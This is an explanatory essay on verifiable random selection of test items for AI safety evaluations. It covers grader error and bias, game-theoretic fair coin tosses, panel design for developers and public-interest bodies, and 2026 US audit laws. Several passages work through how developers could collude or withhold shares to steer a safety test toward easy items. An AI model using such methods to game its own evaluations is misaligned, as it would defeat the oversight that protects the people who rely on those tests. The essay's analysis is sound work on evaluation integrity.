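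Testing a model on a set of prompts and testing it with an adaptive attack cannot replace each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states that a high success rate for an adaptive attack "does not necessarily describe ordinary-user risk", and that a low rate on one set of prompts does not prove that a model is robust. A random draw works well for estimating ordinary-user risk if the question bank resembles what users ask, but a tester has to employ a determined attacker to find out what one could achieve.

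### Who grades the answers

Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct or harmful. For red-team prompts this is often another AI model, and its mistakes go straight into the score. If a model's true failure rate is α, the average reported rate is

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers, yet the reported failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent. This can happen if the grader wrongly flags 30 per cent of the first model's harmless answers and only 16 per cent of the second's, but also catches more of the first model's harmful answers, which keeps its overall accuracy the same for both. They also cite a real case in which researchers' graders often mistook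 a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand and the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, the reported failure rate will be about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true rate. If the grader instead misses half of all harmful answers, finding none in a sample of 500 shows only that the true rate is below 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a grader that misses nothing.

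Graders may also favour certain models. Pardasani and Singh tested this in a pilot with 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Three models wrote the answers and seven graded them, once without the writing model's name and once with it. No model graded its own answers. On factual questions the name made little difference overall. On political questions Llama 3.3 70B gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B an average of 1.56 points more when it was shown the name.

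That result rests on nine questions and is one of many comparisons. The two main tables contain 36 pairs of grader and author, of which three have a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about two. None of the 36 passes the usual correction for that many comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0014; the smallest in the tables is 0.0042. The paper's formula also subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive difference should mean that the name lowered the score, but the text describes positive differences as increases. The pilot is a reason to run a larger study, but it does not establish that graders are biased.

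Pardasani and Singh's remedy is for the grader to commit to its score before it learns the author's name. They built a demonstration on a test blockchain but ran their grading experiment by hand on a website, so the experiment did not test whether committed grading removes any bias.

The commitment proves that the grader did not change its score after the author's name was officially announced. It cannot prove that the grader didn't already know the name, because the operator could have disclosed it earlier, and Pardasani and Singh note that a model might recognise an author from the style. A grader could also withhold its score after learning the name, just as a party can withhold its share in the jury draw. The rules would have to name a substitute grader in advance and keep the author's name from it too.

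A committed score can also be wrong even if nobody cheated. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model under test. A second random draw could help by picking answers for human experts to regrade after the first grader has committed to all its scores. The experts should not see those scores, and they need enough answers from each model to tell whether the grader scores one model more harshly than another.

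## Is one honest party enough when the parties are AI developers?

The one-honest-party guarantee holds mathematically if one share is uniformly random and independent of all the others. Whether it protects an AI test depends on what a company has to do to supply such a share and whether it has any reason to.

### What an honest party has to do

A drawing party counts as honest if it picks its share at random, keeps it secret until the reveal, reveals it on time, and has no side agreement with another party. Its motives don't matter, so a company that cares only about winning can qualify, and a well-meaning public body does not if it submits a favourite number instead of a random one.

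Secrecy is the easiest of these conditions to break unnoticed. Suppose an institute and a developer draw an item together, and an employee of the institute tells the developer the institute's share before the developer has committed to its own. The developer can then choose a share that produces the item it wants, and the public record will look normal. If the leak happens after the developer has committed, the developer only learns the result early.

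The guarantee fails if all the parties collude. Silva and colleagues therefore call the choice of parties a critical requirement. In a trial, they rely on the prosecutor and the defence lawyer having opposing interests, but AI developers have opposing interests only in some kinds of test.

### When developers are opponents

In a ranking, one developer can rise only if another falls. If two developers draw the test questions together, a sample that favours one model hurts the other's rank, and a sample that is equally easy for both leaves the order unchanged. Each developer protects itself by keeping its own share of the draw random and secret, as the prosecutor and the defence do when drawing jurors.

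A ranking usually includes models whose developers take no part in the draw. The developers who do take part could all agree on a sample that makes a newcomer or a university laboratory look bad.

Developers may have no opposing interests in a pass-or-fail safety test, because every model can pass. In the earlier example, a model that solves 70 per cent of a very large bank has a 21 per cent chance of reaching a pass mark of 72 per cent on 400 random items. If three such models find different items hard, all three pass on about one sample in a hundred. If their developers are the only parties to the draw and know how their models do on each item, they can use a computer to find a combination of shares that produces such a sample within seconds. They then run the protocol with those shares, and every hash and signature is valid. By trying a million combinations, they could find a sample on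 which one of the models scores about 81 per cent.

Some developers may still prefer a hard sample. One whose model passes comfortably might want its rivals to fail. Developers also disagree about auditing in general. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill requiring audits of AI developers, while three technology trade groups opposed it. But a company can support audits and still hope for easy questions in its own audit. Anyone designing a panel for a safety test should assume that all the developers want easy questions.

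### Coin tosses with something at stake

Cleve's theorem concerns protocols in which nobody can bias the result in any direction. A weaker requirement is that nobody can bias it in their own favour. Suppose Anna and Ben toss a coin for a prize over the telephone, and whoever fails to reveal a number loses. Anna can still bias the toss by going silent, but then Ben wins the prize, so she has no reason to.

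Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, extended this idea to larger groups. Each party publicly bets on 0 or 1 and receives one unit if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The most relevant here of their several definitions of fairness requires that no coalition, even one of everybody except a single honest party, can noticeably raise its members' total expected winnings by cheating. The definition uses the total because members can compensate each other afterwards.

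They proved that this is possible if all the parties except one bet the same way. Suppose one party, the dissenter, bets on 0 and the rest bet on 1:

1. Everyone commits to a random bit, which is a 0 or a 1.
2. The dissenter reveals its bit.
3. The others reveal theirs.
4. If any of the others fails to reveal, the result is 0. Otherwise everyone adds up the revealed bits, and the result is 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. If the dissenter failed to reveal, its bit doesn't count.

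With four parties, the dissenter might reveal a 1 and the others 0, 1 and 0. The total is 2, so the result is 0 and the dissenter wins. The last party could foresee this and refuse to reveal its bit, but the result would still be 0.

The dissenter cannot gain from silence either, because it has to decide while the other bits are still secret. If it conspires with exactly one other party, one of them wins and the other loses, so their total is always one unit. If it conspires with two or more, the coalition prefers a 1, and silence from anyone but the dissenter produces a 0. Whenever a coalition does reveal its bits, the honest party's random bit makes 0 and 1 equally likely. The proof also needs commitments that nobody can copy or adapt, which rules out the copying attack on the jury draw.

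### Two on each side

With at least two parties on each side, no protocol can meet the same standard. For example, if two parties bet on 0 and two bet on 1, exactly two win whatever the result, so any three can gain only what the fourth loses. If no three can gain, no group can therefore harm an honest party.

The four parties can form two pairs, each with one party that bet on 0 and one that bet on 1. If one pair could shift the result towards 0 by stopping early, it would harm the member of the other pair who bet on 1, and if it could shift the result towards 1, it would harm the member who bet on 0. So neither pair can shift the result at all. Treating each pair as a single party then gives a perfectly fair two-party toss, which Cleve proved impossible. Uneven splits, such as two against five, need a much longer proof.

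Chung and colleagues also show that a weaker definition can be met for any split. It requires only that no coalition can make all its members better off. To meet it, one party from each side tosses a coin against the other, and a party that goes silent loses. The definition offers little protection when the parties are companies, because a company can easily pay a partner to accept a loss.

The impossibility result assumes that all but one party may cheat. Wu, Asharov and Shi, in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, worked out what is possible against smaller coalitions. With two parties on each side, each side can name a representative, and the two representatives toss a coin. No coalition of two can gain from cheating. If it contains both representatives, one wins and the other loses, and if it contains only one, the other is honest. A coalition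 of three can gain, because it can include both representatives and a third member who gains from the result they arrange.

In general, let a be the number of parties on the smaller side and b the number on the larger. The largest coalition that a protocol can withstand has

b − ⌊a/2⌋ members if b ≥ 5a/2, and

⌊2b/3 − a/6⌋ + ⌈a/2⌉ members otherwise,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. The limit is one higher if the two sides are equal and odd. With seven parties, the limit is six if one party stands against six, and four if the split is two against five or three against four. A protocol that allows no bias at all can withstand only three.

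These results assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants. They also do not rule out empty threats, in which a player threatens to do something that would hurt itself as well. For instance, a developer could threaten to walk out of a voluntary test, and the other parties might change their behaviour even if the developer would never actually leave.

### From two results to many

A ranking is closer to a contest in which every player wants to win. Chung, Chan and colleagues study such a contest in *Game-Theoretic Fairness Meets Multi-Party Protocols*, where players choose a leader at random and each wants to be chosen. The players can hold a knockout tournament of coin tosses, and anyone who goes silent loses the toss. Even a coalition of most of the players cannot raise its members' combined chance of winning or lower an honest player's chance. The tosses have to take place round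 by round, because if the players committed to the numbers for all their tosses at the start and then revealed them all at once, a majority coalition could make sure of winning.

A tournament could settle which developer's model goes first, but it cannot pick test items. Each sample of items gives every developer a somewhat higher or lower score rather than making one the winner, and the developers rank the possible samples differently. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 50 items from 338.

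Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) found that a combination of coin tosses that are each fair in the game-theoretic sense may not itself be fair, so a tester cannot simply build a fair sample from such tosses. They designed new protocols for draws with many possible results, and some of these protocols withstand coalitions of half the parties or more.

Those protocols did not cover parties who attach a different value to every result, as developers would. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives protocols for such parties. One withstands coalitions with a majority of the parties, and another withstands coalitions whose members have most of the total value at stake. Measuring a coalition by its stake matters if one developer has more at stake in a test than all the others together. A tester would have trouble finding out how much each developer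 has at stake, since developers have little reason to disclose it. *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) considers parties who keep their preferences to themselves.

*Game Theory Does Not Always Help* (Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such coin toss can withstand a coalition of half the parties if the cheats have unlimited computing power, except in one special case with four parties and a lone dissenter. The protocols therefore depend on ordinary cryptographic assumptions, as hashes and signatures do.

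They also depend on a public channel where everyone sees the same messages. Liu-Zhang and colleagues proved that without one, no protocol can withstand a coalition of even a third of the parties, again with one exception, the case of six parties with a lone dissenter. Parties to a test draw should therefore post their commitments and shares on a public record, instead of sending them separately to each other as in the jury draw.

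### When all the players agree

All these definitions protect the parties from one another. Chung, Guo and colleagues set aside, as trivial, the case where everyone bets on the same outcome. If every party wants a 1, the protocol should announce a 1. Everyone wins, so nobody can gain by cheating, and the toss satisfies all their definitions of fairness.

If five developers all want an easy safety test, the same reasoning implies that giving them one is fair, because no player objects. But the players don't include the people who will live with the models. Tossing a coin anyway would not help, because the five could agree on their numbers in advance.

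So a panel for a safety test needs at least one member who does not share the developers' interest. Adding one gives a unanimous panel a lone dissenter, and the strongest positive result holds in that case.

### A test draw with a lone dissenter

Suppose five developers and a government institute draw the items for a pass-or-fail test. The holder has committed to the bank, and the developers have frozen their models. The coin toss could become a test draw like this:

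1. The institute and the developers publish commitments to random shares.
2. The institute reveals its share. If it fails to do so, everyone starts again with new shares.
3. The developers reveal their shares.
4. If all five have done so, the sum of the six shares is the seed for the sample.
5. If any developer has withheld its share, all five models fail the test.

The institute cannot steer the sample by staying silent, because it has not seen any developer's share. A developer that foresees a bad sample cannot gain by staying silent either, because silence counts as failing and no sample is worse for it than that. The institute's share keeps the sample random even if all five developers collude, and one honest developer's share is enough if the institute colludes with the other four.

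If the institute's share is missing, step 2 restarts the draw, whereas the coin toss would continue without that share. Under the coin toss's rule, five colluding developers could commit to shares that add up to an easy sample without the institute's, then knock the institute offline. They gain nothing from a restart, because they have to commit again without knowing the institute's new share.

Failing all five developers when one withholds its share closes a loophole, though it looks harsh. If only the silent developer were punished and the others got a new draw, a developer whose model was certain to fail could help a partner whose model had a 21 per cent chance of passing. By withholding its share whenever the sample was bad for the partner, it would raise the partner's chance to 37 per cent. It would lose nothing, because its own model would have failed anyway.

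The collective penalty creates a different danger, since a developer whose model has no chance of passing can now make its rivals fail too. Chung, Guo and colleagues treat protection against this as a separate kind of fairness, in which no coalition can harm an honest party. They proved that when there are three or more parties and all but one prefer the same outcome, no protocol can guarantee this fairness against a coalition that may break any rule. Accidents would also trigger the penalty. If each developer had a 1 per cent chance of a technical failure during the reveal, all of them would fail about one test in twenty.

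A milder rule would be to test all the models on the whole bank if a developer withholds its share. A model that solves 70 per cent of the bank cannot reach 72 per cent on that test, so its developer has no reason to withhold. A model that would pass on the whole bank could escape an unlucky sample, but it deserves to pass. Testing on the whole bank is expensive, though, and may expose every item. The rule also works badly when a developer cares about the score itself, because the developer could replace every below-average sample with an average result. Its expected gain would be 0.9 points, the same as from a blind redraw.

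Methods such as secret sharing and timed commitments avoid these trade-offs. They let the other parties recover a missing share, so withholding a share no longer changes the sample.

The theorem supports the design only loosely. The penalty for silence in the coin toss is one of the two normal results, but in the test draw it is a verdict that the draw itself can't produce, so somebody has to be willing to impose it on five large companies. The theorem also assumes that all the developers want the same result. If two of them prefer a hard sample that fails the others, each side has at least two parties, and the guarantee against coalitions of all but one no longer applies.

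Unlike the dissenter in the coin toss, who wants a particular result, a good institute wants only a representative sample. But its role fits the theorem better than it first appears. An institute under political pressure to look tough could not steer the draw towards hard items on its own, because it has to reveal its share first.

### Parties that cannot tell easy items from hard ones

Game theory offers no protection when every party on the panel colludes, but collusion, like withholding, benefits them only if somebody knows which items are easy for which model. Without that knowledge, choosing the item numbers gives them no more advantage than drawing them at random.

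A developer is no longer blind to the items if it wrote or commissioned some of them, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, or if it saw them in its logs when somebody tested an earlier model through its API. It can also learn about the items from the holder without reading any. A list marking each of 338 items as easy or hard for a particular model takes up only 43 bytes, so it would fit in a text message.

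Publishing category labels lets outsiders check what a bank contains, but it also shows a developer where its model is weak. Suppose half the prompts concern cyberattacks and half concern self-harm, and a model fails on 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. A developer that knows only the labels would gain about a sixth as much from withholding as one that knows the result for every prompt. The tester can remove this advantage by drawing a fixed number of prompts from each category, so that every possible sample has the same mix.

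The order of the list can reveal the same information. If the holder adds new, harder items at the end, a high number signals a hard item. The holder should shuffle the bank before committing to it.

Auditors can also stop being blind to the test prompts. AVERI graded Gemini's answers in the double-blind pilot, so it knows which of those prompts the model failed. If it joined a draw from the same prompts for the next version of Gemini, it would be the best-informed party. That matters little if AVERI is honest, but it makes AVERI a more useful partner for anyone who wants to rig the draw. A body that has never seen the prompts or the answers is a safer choice.

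The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. That knowledge is a good reason to involve developers in designing safety measures, but it doesn't justify including them in the draw, because drawing a share takes no expertise.

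### Who should sit on the panel

A panel could include only developers, or developers and public-interest bodies such as a government institute, an auditor or a civil-society group. The tester could also leave developers out and use a public beacon.

| Panel | Who must collude to choose the sample | Who can withhold a share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | All the developers | Any developer |
| Developers and public-interest bodies | All the developers and all the other bodies | Any member |
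| Threshold beacon | Nobody can choose it once the key exists | Nobody |

A developers-only panel may be good enough for a ranking if every ranked developer has a seat. It is the worst choice for a safety test, because all the members may want the same easy questions drawn.

Adding public-interest bodies helps only if they are independent of the developers. AVERI is a natural candidate. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI effective and universal. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who, according to Brundage, want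 more accountability. Gifts from critical employees are not the same as company funding, and nothing suggests that they have influenced AVERI, but a panel should still not depend on AVERI alone.

Civil-society groups have taken a clearer stand against the companies. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. A group that has publicly said AI companies cannot be trusted to set safety rules would be unlikely to conspire with them to make a test easier. It might be tempted to make the test harder, but one honest share from any other party would prevent that.

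More public-interest seats make a conspiracy of the whole panel less likely, but they complicate the lone-dissenter design. Suppose an institute and an auditor must both reveal their shares before the developers do, and the auditor is secretly colluding with all five developers. Once the institute reveals its share, the conspirators know the sample. If they dislike it, the auditor can withhold its share and force a restart. A lone institute can't do this, because it reveals its share first.

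The public-interest bodies can avoid the problem by having no secret shares to leak or withhold. After the developers have committed, the bodies can roll ten-sided dice together in front of a camera. The last digit of each round's total becomes one digit of their joint share. Sixty-one rounds would produce enough digits to allow every possible sample of 50 items from 338. The developers then reveal their shares as before.

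The best reason to have developers take part is that it deprives them of an excuse for failing. A developer that contributed a random share and kept it secret cannot plausibly claim that the others rigged the draw against it, because its own share was enough to make the sample random. With a beacon, it could claim that enough operators had colluded to learn the value early and had told the holder, who then arranged the bank to suit that value. A developer that has just failed a safety test may make this claim in court, although the claim would be weak if the holder had a dated commitment to the bank.

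However, each developer on the panel is another party that can withhold its share and that the tester might have to punish. A beacon needs no penalties and no meeting. The public might also think that developers who take part in the draw have a say in the test, although contributing a random share gives them no influence over the question bank, the pass mark or the grading.

As a compromise, each developer could openly publish a number before the beacon releases its value, and the seed would be made from the numbers and the value together. No developer could withhold its number after seeing the value, because the number would already be public. But this would protect the developers less. If the beacon's operators told one developer the value in advance, and that developer published last, it could pick a number that gave it the sample it wanted.

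For a safety test with legal consequences, combining the dice with the developers' shares gives the strongest assurance, as long as someone can enforce the penalty for withholding a share. For a routine test, a beacon is simpler and gives developers fewer opportunities to interfere.

### What the 2026 audit laws require

American lawmakers have begun to require outside audits of AI developers, but have focused on who the auditor is. Illinois has gone furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed such a requirement, but it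 was dropped during negotiations that the NYU Stern Center describes as heavily influenced by the industry.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the developer choose the auditor and pay for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer.

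The audit provisions contain no rule on who selects test items or red-team prompts. There is little need for one, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's requirements, including the company's own published safety framework. The NYU Stern Center points out that the auditor does not assess what the model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. A company could choose all its own test prompts and still pass if its framework provided for that.

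A developer could also write a verifiable draw into its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that the draw took place. The developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and may redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The record of a draw would be easier to publish in full than much of the other audit evidence, since it consists of hashes, signatures and random numbers that reveal nothing about the model or the prompts.

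The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. At least twice a year, large developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. CAISI's director could ask for extra audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could issue rules on minimum quality standards. The government would have some control over who audits a developer and when, but licensing the auditor does not determine who picks the prompts.

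In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that is based on the draft and also proposes audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A top OpenAI executive supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, including one with an audit requirement, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

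Illinois could act sooner without a new law. The NYU Stern Center suggests the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. If the agency does so before the first audits in 2028, it could recommend that whenever a developer's framework relies on a sample of test prompts, someone other than the developer control the draw.
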